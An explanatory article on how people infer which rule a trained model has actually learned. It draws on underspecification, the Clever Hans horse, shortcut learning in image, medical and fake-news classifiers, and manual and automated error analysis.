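# Inferring what a machine learning model has learned from its errors and deployment feedback

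## The intended rule and the learned rule

A machine learning model is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a diagnosis, by a rule that no programmer wrote. The model learns this rule in training, when developers supply examples and a procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match them. The learned rule may differ from the one the developers intended. For example, a spam filter may sort a thousand messages correctly because it responds to the wording of bulk advertising, or because most of the spam in the collection happened to pass through one mail server. Both rules give the same results on those messages. If the filter later makes mistakes that only one of the rules would produce, those mistakes are evidence about which rule it learned.

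### Training, test and deployment data

In supervised learning, the most common setting, each training example pairs an input with a label, the answer someone has judged correct. For a spam filter, the input is a message and the label is "spam" or "not spam". The model can represent many functions from inputs to labels, and its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine which one it computes. The training procedure runs examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. After many rounds, the average error on the training data is small. The basic procedure uses only this average to evaluate a function, so an unintended function with the same average error as the intended one counts as equally good.

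A model could also do well by memorising its examples, so developers keep some labelled examples out of training and score the finished model on them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which the test data are a random draw from the same source as the training data. A good score is then evidence that the model will perform well on average on further data from that source. Deployment data, the inputs that arrive once people rely on the model, may come from a different source, such as another hospital or next year's mail.

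A model that answers yes or no can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a yes where the right answer was no, such as when a spam filter blocks a letter from the bank. A false negative is a no where the right answer was yes, such as when the filter lets spam through. Overall accuracy counts both kinds of error together, which can mislead badly. If one message in twenty is spam, a filter that never flags anything is 95% accurate, and all its errors are false negatives.

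The intended rule is the way of deciding that developers wanted the model to learn. The decision basis, which may differ from it, is what actually determines the model's output: the input features the model uses and how it combines them.

### Why the test score leaves the rule open

Two rules that give the same answer on every input from a data source will have identical scores on any test set from that source, however large. Rules that rarely disagree are also hard to tell apart by their scores, because their accuracies can differ by no more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. If they disagree on one input in a thousand, their accuracies differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and a random test set of a thousand inputs has about a 37% chance of containing none of the inputs on which they disagree.

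D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many different models with about equally good test scores. Their simplest example is a standard model of how an infection spreads. Early in an epidemic, the number of cases grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early data determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days and a β of 0.7 per day with a D of 2 days both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected with the first pair of values and under 5% with the second. In the two forecasts that D'Amour and colleagues plot, the peaks are orders of magnitude apart, and which forecast the fitting procedure returns depends on the arbitrary starting value of D.

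The same thing happens with language. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, a hundred times on one collection of sentence pairs to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. The copies differed only in random details of training. On held-out pairs from the collection, all hundred scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy there ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the hundred. One group did relatively well on a test of this kind and used syntax. The other failed and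 worked more or less from a bag of words, which ignores order and so is the same for both sentences about the doctor and the lawyer.

This also happens with models simpler than neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues built a thousand linear predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, each using a different selection of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. All did about equally well on British test subjects. Their performance varied much more on people outside that group, and a predictor's rank on the first test barely predicted its rank on the second (a correlation of 0.135).

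The change between the two tests is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains that features that were predictive in training can become irrelevant or misleading under such a shift. *Model Science* (2025) reports that models have repeatedly done worse than first advertised when someone validates them for a specific context.

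A model can learn a wrong rule for two reasons. Sometimes the wrong rule scores better on the training data because it uses a feature that really is predictive there but will be useless in deployment. Sometimes it scores no better than the intended rule, and the model learns it by chance. D'Amour and colleagues point out that models trained in the same way should show the same defects in the first case, while in the second the defects will vary from one training run to the next.

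### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse in Berlin named Hans was correctly answering questions in arithmetic and other subjects. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, showed him daily in a courtyard and charged nothing. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) describes how the horse answered by tapping his right forefoot. When asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped 9 and then 10. He gave the factors of 28, named the day of the week for a date, and spelled words using a numbered table of letters. He also answered other people when von Osten was away, which made fraud hard to believe. In September a group of thirteen people, including a circus manager and the director of the zoo, watched for tricks and found none.

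Hans could have reached each correct answer by working it out or by getting it from someone who had. Carl Stumpf, a psychologist who had sat on the September commission, opened an investigation in October, and his co-worker Pfungst ran the experiments. Pfungst began by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. In some trials he held up number cards that only Hans could see. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the answer, so a tired or sulky horse would have done badly in both.

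| Task | Comparison | Correct with the questioner's help available | Correct without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading number cards | Questioner knows the number or does not | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | Questioner knows the sum or does not | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Finding a word among placards | Questioner knows its place or does not | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Tapping a requested number, in large blinders | Horse sees the questioner or does not | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

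The last row comes from Pfungst's next experiment. Hans depended on the questioner, and Pfungst wanted to know through which sense, so he tested sight first. With Hans wearing blinders, the questioner stood beside him, out of view, and asked for a number, then stepped forward into view and asked again. In 11 further trials, the observers could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner around the blinders. Hans answered 18% of these correctly.

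With the smaller blinders that von Osten first supplied, Hans scored 24% when he certainly could not see the questioner, 82% when he could, and 72% in the 39 trials where it was unclear whether he could. Von Osten counted the unclear trials as unseen. On that count, Hans got about half his answers right without seeing the questioner, which makes the explanation that he relied on visual cues look false.

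Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After setting a problem, a questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up and Hans stopped. The jerk was so small that other observers missed it, and none of the questioners knew they made these movements. Stopwatch timings were mixed for von Osten, whose jerks were the hardest to see, but clear for Pfungst himself, whose head moved before the hoof in over 90% of the measurements.

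Pfungst got better proof by giving the signal on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the horse reached 20, and Hans stopped at 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until 14, and Hans stopped at 14. Twenty-six such trials gave the same result. A conflict case is an input like these, where the suspected cue points to one answer and the intended rule to another. One conflict case is as informative as a great many ordinary trials.

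### What the failures added

If Hans could read numbers, he should have scored about as well on the cards nobody else could see as on the others, near 98%. He scored 8%. When the questioner knew the answer and stood in view, Hans could have succeeded either by reading the numbers or by reacting to the questioner, so another thousand correct answers under those conditions would not have shown which he was doing.

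A failure alone would have proved much less. Von Osten could explain it by saying that Hans could tell when a questioner didn't know the answer and lost respect for him. Alternating between questioners who knew the answer and questioners who didn't could not rule this out. The blinder tests did, because the questioner knew the number every time and Hans still failed when he could not see the questioner. Discomfort could not explain the failures either, since Hans wore the blinders in both conditions. Ruling out these alternatives required comparing failures with successes in more than one kind of test.

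Hans's wrong answers had little to do with the problem and a good deal to do with who was asking. In one run with cards that von Osten had not seen, Hans answered 14, 8, 9, 17 and 9 when the numbers were 8, 4, 7, 10 and 3. When Count zu Castell, a less practised questioner, asked seventeen questions, thirteen of the answers were 2, 3 or 4. The answers differed because von Osten could concentrate for a long time before his head moved, and the count could not. The near misses also varied with the questioner's concentration, and Pfungst called the horse a faithful mirror of the questioner's errors. In a series of 31 trials when C. G. Schillings, an explorer who often showed the horse, was concentrating well, all the errors were one tap too few. In a series of 40 when he was nervous and distracted, 40% of the answers were one tap too many.

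Hans's admirers put great weight on the times he had been right and the questioner wrong, which should not have happened if he took his answers from the questioner. Pfungst could find records of only seven such cases. In four, he thought the questioner had probably lost attention for a tap or two and landed on the right number by luck. The records of the other three were not detailed enough to tell. Von Osten also ran his own experiments to show that Hans heard the questions he spoke inwardly. Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong with his hearing supposedly blocked, and none of 28 wrong with it open. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans also answered correctly in the blocked condition. Von Osten had known what ought to happen in each trial, and his posture had presumably cued Hans to produce that result.

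*All I Hear is Noise* (2026) defines the Clever Hans effect in machine learning as strong performance that relies on unintended features correlated with a dataset's labels, instead of the phenomenon the model was meant to learn. One of its examples reverses Pfungst's test. Researchers covered the lungs in chest X-rays, and certain models still detected COVID-19 as well as before. Their success was evidence of a problem, because a model that relied on the lungs should have failed. Successes can therefore be informative as well as failures. The useful cases are those on which the candidate rules predict different results, and for a model that does well on its test set, these will often be errors.

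### Evidence from behaviour and evidence from inside

Once a model is in use, people can look for such cases in its errors, alerts and deployment feedback. Errors are the most direct source, since somebody already knows the right answer and can compare. Alerts are outputs of a detection model that flag something in the world for people to act on, such as a suspicious payment. An unexpected alert may be a mistake or a discovery, and someone has to check to find out which. Deployment feedback is everything else that comes back from real use: outcomes, corrections, complaints, ratings and logs.

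All three concern what the model does, and a person can study them without access to its parameters. A common technique for inspecting the internals instead produces a heatmap of the parts of an input that contributed most to the output. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that audits with such methods have repeatedly uncovered failures in models with high accuracy. An audit can be done before anything has gone wrong, while evidence from errors is available only afterwards. But a heatmap shows only which parts of the input mattered, so someone still has to work out what rule the model applies to them and check that it does. Behaviour can show that a rule predicts the outputs, but not what computation produces them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes that point by comparing Hans with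 an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs, and applies the same caution to the explanations that models produce about models.

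## Shortcut learning

The image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag had learned a shortcut, a decision rule that succeeds on data like the training data and fails when conditions change. The tag was its cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't what the task is about. The usual definition of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which sorts decision rules by the tests they pass.

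### Defining a shortcut

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (Geirhos et al., 2020) gives the toy example of a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures made the same way, but it did no better than guessing when the positions no longer matched the shapes. It had learned to classify the pictures by the position of the object instead of its shape.

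At least three rules would have worked on the original pictures: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The table compares them with two worse rules.

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same source | Positions changed | Sizes changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
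| Memorise the training pictures | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Go by location | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| Count white pixels | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| Go by shape | Works | Works | Works | Works |

Geirhos and colleagues describe the rules a model could learn as nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule. Some of those rules fit the training data, fewer also pass a test on new data from the same source, and fewer still keep working when conditions change. A shortcut is a rule that passes the same-source test but fails when conditions change.

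The last two columns show that a change of conditions exposes only the shortcuts it disturbs. A researcher who varied the sizes but not the positions would have found nothing wrong with the location rule. The training pictures also give no reason to prefer shape to location. People expect the network to use shape, but Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule depends on the observer. Whether a network can learn a particular shortcut also depends on its design. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a picture, could not have learned this location rule.

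### Overfitting, leakage and social bias

A model overfits when its rule fits the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source, as a rule that memorises the examples does. An ordinary test set reveals overfitting but not a shortcut, because the cue that the shortcut relies on is also in the test data.

Data leakage is a fault in how people assemble data. It occurs when the test answers are already in the training set, for instance because the same article appears in both the training and test sets, or when the inputs contain information that will be missing in real use. Leakage can supply the cue for a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Those judgments may have rested on information that was not in the photographs. In real use, the classifier is supposed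 to help doctors make that judgment, so the ink would not be there yet.

Social bias is only partly a matter of shortcut learning, and Geirhos and colleagues link some, but not all, problems of unfair algorithms to shortcuts. Amazon built a hiring tool from past hiring decisions, and the tool preferred men, using gender as a cue. Geirhos and colleagues report that removing applicants' names did not help because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. But if the managers whose decisions supplied the labels favoured men and continue to do so, a model that copies them will also agree with next year's labels. Its unfairness will not make it fail tests that use those labels.

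### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has X-rays of 1,000 patients with a disease and 1,000 healthy people. One of its scanners prints a small marker on every image it takes. That scanner is near the ward for the sickest patients, so the marker appears on 95% of the diseased images and 5% of the healthy ones. A model that uses only the marker classifies 95% of each group correctly. A model that uses the lesion, the visible damage from the disease, classifies 90% of each group correctly. On a test set from this hospital, the model that uses the marker looks better.

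At a second hospital the marker is independent of the disease and appears on half the images in each group. The marker rule now gets 500 of the diseased images and 500 of the healthy ones right, which is 50%. The lesion rule still gets 90%. (With equal groups, the marker rule scores 50% whatever share of the images carries the marker.)

The first hospital could have discovered the problem from its own test set. If the lesion rule's mistakes have nothing to do with the marker, the errors fall like this:

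| Images at the first hospital | Number | Errors of the marker rule | Errors of the lesion rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diseased, marker present | 950 | 0 | 95 |
| Diseased, marker absent | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Healthy, marker present | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Healthy, marker absent | 950 | 0 | 95 |
| All | 2,000 | 100 | 200 |

The marker rule is wrong on every image in the two rows of conflict cases, where the marker points to the wrong answer, and on none in the other two rows. The lesion rule is wrong on 10% of the images in every row. The overall scores, 95% for the marker rule and 90% for the lesion rule, don't show this difference in where the errors fall.

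The method requires someone to have suspected the marker and recorded which images carry it. Where nobody has, there are methods for finding failing slices, subsets of cases that share a describable property. The method also needs conflict cases, and the more reliable a cue is in the original data, the fewer of these there are and the fewer errors there are to learn from. If the marker agreed with the disease on 99.9% of images, the test set would contain two conflict cases. If it always agreed, there would be none, and the marker rule would make no errors.

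Image classifiers make both kinds of error in the table. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that miss a cow on a beach and networks that label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. A missed cow alone could mean that the network recognizes cows poorly. The hillside error is harder to explain that way, because the photograph contained no animal to misjudge.

### Why training produces shortcuts

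In the marker example, the shortcut is the most accurate rule available. Suppose a model has one yes-or-no reading from the marker and another from the lesion, and their errors are independent. The readings disagree on 280 of the 2,000 images, and the marker is right on 190 of those. The model therefore scores highest by always following the marker and ignoring the lesion. D'Amour and colleagues call failures of this kind structural, because the wrong rule scores best on the data.

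More data from the same source will not remove the reward for learning shortcuts. Cows do stand on grass most of the time, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets contain many such regularities. Training also requires only that a classifier separate the categories it is given, so it can use any feature that does this without representing what a cat is. Standard image networks rely so heavily on surface texture that they classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. In extreme cases, a classifier's decision has depended on a single pixel.

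Simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules before complicated ones, also contributes to shortcut learning. A common test uses Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour mostly matches the label. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) used a version with two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, where 90% of the images in one class were red and 90% in the other were green. Their network learned the colour quickly and the digits later. Their theory links early learning to features that account for a lot of variation, and colour accounted for about 25% of the variation among the raw images, compared with about 17% for the class of digit.

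They define a shortcut in terms of errors. When one of two features is correct, as the digit is here, their measure of shortcut bias is the average of two error rates. One is how often the model gives different answers to two images of the same class in different colours. The other is how often it gives the same answer to two images of different classes in the same colour. A model that used only colour would score 1, and a perfect model would score 0.

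Li and colleagues also prove that any imperfect model has some shortcut feature. However, they construct this feature from the model's own answers, so it need not be something a person could find, such as a marker or a colour.

#### A game-theoretic account

Li and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which describes how behaviours spread through a population, to explain what happens after the early stage. They treat each training example as a player that can push the network's parameters in one of two directions. One mainly strengthens the part of the network that detects the correct feature, and the other mainly strengthens the part that detects the shortcut. A player's payoff is how much its own error falls after the update. The behaviour with the higher payoff becomes more common in the next round, and occasionally an example switches at random.

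The game can settle with all the examples pushing towards the correct feature or all pushing towards the shortcut, depending on how the training procedure groups them. They end up pushing towards the shortcut if every update uses the whole training set, and towards the correct feature if each update uses a small random batch. Roughly, this is because some small batches will by chance contain mostly examples that push towards the correct feature, and these examples do well when grouped together, even while they are rare overall.

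The result depends on the strong assumptions that each example has exactly one correct feature and one shortcut, and that the network has already formed a separate subnetwork for each. Li and colleagues checked the second assumption in a small network whose last hidden layer had 32 neurons. When they retrained the final layer with a penalty that kept only the most useful connections, it used three neurons for the digits and a different one for colour. This supports the assumption for one network on one simple task.

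They also compared training on the whole training set in each update with training on batches of 128. Accuracy on new images from the same source was 97.10% with the whole set and 98.06% with the batches. This one-point gap is weak evidence about shortcuts, because colour agrees with the label in those images too. When measured directly, shortcut bias did fall as the batches became smaller. But developers already train nearly all large networks in small batches, and shortcuts persist. Li and colleagues suggest this is because a network that learns too much of the shortcut early on may be unable to unlearn it.

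#### When the shortcut has no advantage

Underspecification produces shortcuts even when the intended rule would score just as well. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random details of training. On ordinary photographs, the copies' accuracies averaged 75.9% and varied by about a tenth of a percentage point. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7% and varied more than twenty times as much. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

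Larger training sets did not solve this problem. A bigger model first trained on a far larger image collection reached 86.2% accuracy on the ordinary photographs. The accuracy of its copies also varied by about a tenth of a percentage point on those photographs, but by about two points on photographs with very low contrast.

Random details of training can affect how strongly a model uses a cue that its task does not require. D'Amour and colleagues trained a hundred versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and all of them did about equally well. The researchers then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the share of women in each profession was about 0.3 in some versions and 0.7 in others.

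This matters for anyone who reads a rule off a model's errors, because the result may hold only for that copy.

### Chest X-rays

The best-known story about shortcut learning has no documented source, and Geirhos and colleagues call it a legend. In the story, an army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs, but the network learns to detect the weather instead, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days. Medical imaging offers better examples.

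In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. They trained networks to screen for pneumonia on different combinations of the data, then tested them on scans from other hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues report that performance was surprisingly low on scans from new hospitals. The model had learned to identify a scan's hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for example from a metal token that one hospital placed in the image. By combining this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital, it could make a fairly good guess without learning much about pneumonia.

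In a hypothetical set of 2,000 X-rays, half come from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia and half from one where 1% do. A rule that gives every scan from the first hospital the same high risk score, and every scan from the second the same low one, will rank a random sick patient above a random healthy one about 78% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital, the rule does no better than chance. The pooled score hides this failure, but scoring each hospital separately would reveal it without any new data.

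DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported a similar problem in 2021 for networks that detect COVID-19 from X-rays. The networks looked accurate on data like their training data but failed on X-rays from new hospitals. This is consistent with the COVID-19 models that kept working after researchers covered the lungs. These networks are old now, but the problem comes from the data, so anyone who combines X-rays of sick patients from one place with X-rays of healthy patients from another risks recreating it.

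### An audit of a fake-news collection

A person can point to the cue in the X-ray cases, but this is much harder in the dataset that Verma (2026) examined in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*. This widely used dataset contains 21,417 genuine news articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers trained on it routinely score above 0.98 on F1, which reaches 1 only if a classifier flags every fake article and no genuine one.

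Verma first checked for leakage. A classifier given only each article's subject label scored a perfect 1.000, because the genuine and fake articles share no subject labels. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and almost none of the fake ones. About 19% of the articles in an ordinary test split appeared word for word in the training set.

Removing all this made little difference to a simple classifier that weighs individual words and pairs of words. Its score fell from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Verma then deleted the thousand most predictive words, and the classifier still scored 0.926. "Said" and the names of weekdays were among the strongest signs of a genuine article, and "video" and "getty", from picture credits, were among the strongest signs of a fake one. The classifier was distinguishing a news agency's house style from that of websites. Nobody could remove that cue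 by deleting words, or sort the errors by whether an article shows it.

In the next test, the classifiers were trained on some subjects and tested on others. The F1 of the best simple classifier fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067, mostly because the share of fake articles had also fallen, from 46% to 12%, and F1 drops when fake articles are rarer. When Verma resampled the test articles to restore the original share, the score was 0.943. The rest of the drop came from a real loss of ability to tell the articles apart. A bad score under new conditions can therefore have causes other than a shortcut.

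DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, did better than the simple classifier on the ordinary test (0.9993) but much worse on the new subjects (0.259, or 0.689 with the original share restored). It flagged about three quarters of the genuine articles as fake. Its validation score, which developers use to choose among versions of a model, was 0.9995 in the same run, because the validation articles came from the training subjects. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds gave similar results. Splitting the articles by date instead of subject barely exposed the problem, presumably because the house styles had not changed.

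Finally, Verma tested all the models on a separate collection of short political claims checked by the website PolitiFact. They ranked false claims above true ones only 54% to 57% of the time, and none was as accurate as a rule that always answers "real". This is the most striking result in the audit, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the source, because the kind of text changed too: the claims average 18 words and the articles about 415. The subject split also changed several things at once, since the labels partly reflect which publication an article came from. The case for a shortcut is strong because several different tests agree, and it applies to this collection and others built the same way. A better-trained model might still find signs of truth in news text.

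### Language models and multimodal models

Large language models have far more varied training data than these classifiers, but they still learn shortcuts. *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists cues that earlier research found they rely on, including frequent labels, the order of material in the prompt, and particular words. In an older case, BERT did better than chance at picking the right line of argument in one dataset partly by detecting the word "not". Geirhos and colleagues report that a model's performance fell to chance once such superficial correlations were removed from the data.

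Multimodal models, which take images or video along with text, can also learn the shortcut of answering from the question alone. If most questions about the colour of a banana have the answer "yellow", a model can answer most of them correctly without using the image. *GridVQA-X* (2026) describes this reliance on language and another shortcut, in which a model goes from a single noun, colour or shape in the question to a likely answer and ignores how the objects are arranged.

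A model that uses the picture can still take a shortcut. *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (2026) studied small models that answer questions about video, including questions about what would have happened if something had been different. The models could answer these from a simple observation, such as that two objects never touched, instead of working out the alternative events. A model that does this attends to the right evidence but applies the wrong rule to it, so a heatmap showing that it looked at the two objects would not reveal the shortcut.

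### Is a shortcut just a valid statistical rule?

A statistician could object that nothing has gone wrong in most of these cases. The marker does predict the disease at the first hospital, and a model that ignored it would make twice as many errors there. The developers trained the model to be accurate on a given source of data, and it is. If they wanted something else, they should have specified it, and calling the model's rule a shortcut blames the model for their omission. People also use context, and Geirhos and colleagues note that they recognise objects faster in the expected surroundings.

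Much of this objection is right. Calculations on the training data alone cannot label a rule as a shortcut, because someone must also decide what the model is for and under what conditions it has to work. If a spam filter will only see mail that passes through the same servers, and spammers never change servers, then the server is a good feature. The objection also explains why better optimisation does not help in such cases, since the procedure is already doing what its developers specified.

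The objection fails where the rule works only under conditions that the developers had no reason to expect in use. The ink on the skin photographs is the clearest example, because the ink is absent when the classifier is used as intended. Someone who knows this cannot call the rule valid for the job, however strong the correlation was. The objection also does little to address underspecification. When the intended rule would score equally well, the shortcut adds no accuracy, and a random detail of training determines which rule people end up relying on.

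Still, it is a mistake to assume a shortcut every time a model performs poorly. Adapting a rule from animal psychology, Geirhos and colleagues propose that researchers should never credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would adequately explain the result. That is a sensible default before anyone has run controlled tests. But a shortcut explanation is a claim about what the model does, so it has to predict which inputs the model will get wrong. At the first hospital, the marker hypothesis predicts errors on 100 particular images and on none of the other 1,900.

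## How error analysis finds patterns of failure

The marker hypothesis is easy to test once somebody has thought of the marker. People arrive at such hypotheses through error analysis, which means studying a model's mistakes to look for an error pattern, a regularity in which inputs the model gets wrong or which wrong answers it gives. A pattern may come from the model's decision basis, but chance and mistakes in the answer key can also produce one.

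### Reading errors by hand

*Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a manual procedure, adapted from qualitative research, for applications built on language models. Someone who knows the subject reads traces, the full records of what the system did with each request, and writes a free-form note on anything that went wrong. That person then groups similar notes into categories, counts the failures in each, and keeps reading until new traces no longer add or change categories. Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of about 100 varied traces.

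If the wrong outputs are already known, the reader can start with a random sample of them. This avoids the bias of relying on failures that people remember or complain about, which are likely to be the striking ones. It also lets the reader estimate how common each kind of failure is and how likely the sample is to miss one. If one kind makes up 3% of all failures, a random sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of missing it. If 20 of the 100 fall into one category, that category probably makes up between 13% and 29% of all failures. Husain and Shankar also let a software agent search for more examples of failures the reader has already described. This saves reading, but the reader can't use counts from such a sample to estimate how common each failure is.

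The notes should describe what happened in plain words, such as "gave the invoice date instead of the due date". A note like "reasoning error" is already an explanation, and it may be the wrong one. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) says that writing a scoring rubric before looking at any data is a common mistake, and recommends building the categories from human review instead of asking a language model to invent them.

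Larger projects use several readers. For *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), two annotators independently coded a fifth of 705 user reports of failures in open-source language models. They grouped their codes into categories and tested these on unseen reports until they found nothing new. Two annotators then labelled every report, with agreement above 0.92. Such high agreement shows that trained people can apply the categories consistently, but it does not show that each category has a single cause.

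### Comparing failures with successes

Finding out whether a feature of the input is linked to errors requires comparing failures with successes. Suppose a system answers 1,000 customer questions and gets 100 wrong, and 40 of those 100 mention a date. If 360 of the 900 correctly answered questions also mention a date, the error rate is 10% with or without one. If only 90 of the 900 do, the error rate is 31% for questions with a date and 7% for the rest.

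Comparing failures with successes can substantially change the diagnosis. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had several language models discuss a question over multiple rounds before settling on an answer. They classified the errors in 3,211 failed debates and compared those debates with 500 successful ones, 91.2% of which also contained at least one error.

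| Kind of error | Successful debates with it | Failed debates with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

Someone who read only the failures would have found faulty reasoning in a third of them and might well have blamed it. The last row has the largest ratio, 7.5 to 1, but it's less informative than it looks, because a debate that ends on a wrong answer is quite likely to have kept some mistaken idea to the end. The labelling may also have widened the gap, because the categories came from summaries of how debates failed, and the labeller of the successful debates did not know how they had ended.

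### Long outputs

In a long output, one mistake can cause several others. An agent that misreads a delivery date may search the wrong week, find nothing, and tell the customer that the product is sold out. A reader who counts every mistake will record three, although only the first needs explaining. Husain and Shankar therefore advise beginners to note the first failure in each trace and to tag further failures only if they are independent of it.

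Pitre and colleagues measured how often one error followed another. After the models agreed too early, they ignored a tool's result in 11.6% of cases, 2.79 times the rate expected for debates of the same length at the same round. Early agreement also followed ignored corrections, so the order of two errors in one trace doesn't show which caused the other.

The first mistake may also be harmless. Most of the successful debates contained errors too, but the models recovered or the error made no difference. It therefore helps to record both the first mistake in each failed trace and any later point at which the system had what it needed to correct it.

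### When language models sort the errors

Reading thousands of traces is slow, so developers increasingly have a language model sort them. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows that this can fail badly. Beesetty gave twelve models mathematical word problems in eleven languages. Another copy of one of them, Claude Sonnet 5, then checked each answer for evidence of several kinds of failure. In one kind, which Beesetty called Compositional Collapse, a model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. In another, Reasoning Drift, a model starts soundly but later makes a mistake that carries into the following steps.

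About half of the 1,546 failures had evidence for more than one category. A program gave each failure a single label by checking the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. When the program checked Collapse first, Collapse was the most common label in all twelve models, and when it checked Drift first, Drift was the most common in eleven. Across all possible orders, Collapse's share of the failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

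Native speakers of each language then judged a sample of the answers. Beesetty measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The speakers and the inspector agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (κ = 0.932). All four of their disagreements involved cut-off text, including two in which the speaker's copy ended before the final answer. But they agreed only 50.7% of the time on whether a failure was a case of Collapse. They would have agreed 45.7% of the time by chance, so κ was only 0.093.

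From this result alone, one might conclude that Collapse was too vague to measure. But when a second group of native speakers judged the same failures, the two groups agreed with each other fairly well (κ = 0.659). Beesetty then gave the same inspector model the instructions that the people had received, word for word. Its agreement with the second group rose to 0.636, so most of the trouble had come from the original prompt. (Both groups had seen the same worked example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading of the category.)

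Other studies check automatic labels against human ones from the start. Pitre and colleagues' automatic labels scored 0.84 against labels that people had agreed on, where 1 is a perfect match. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), a study of errors in code written by language models, compared several automatic classifiers on examples that two experts had labelled independently, and used the best one for the rest. A classifier also needs a way to leave an error unclassified. The instructions in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) include a "Hard to Analyze" category for ambiguous errors. Under these instructions, the language model also sorts errors by the skill that was lacking, which assumes that a missing skill was the cause.

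### Searching for slices automatically

Slice discovery software looks for groups of similar cases on which a model does badly, without anyone naming the groups in advance. An influential early example is Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built mainly for images. It works in three steps:

1. A separate network turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar inputs have similar lists. The network also embeds text, and a picture of a dog ends up near the phrase "a dog".
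2. A clustering procedure groups the cases by their embeddings, their correct labels and the model's predictions. Because it uses the labels and predictions, it tends to put errors of the same type together. A setting controls how much weight they get relative to the similarity of the inputs.
3. For each group, Domino averages the embeddings, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase closest to what is left.

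To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues constructed 1,235 problems, each with a known slice where the model did badly. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. On ordinary photographs, Domino's top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give a false sense of security, since a model may fail on slices that the tool misses.

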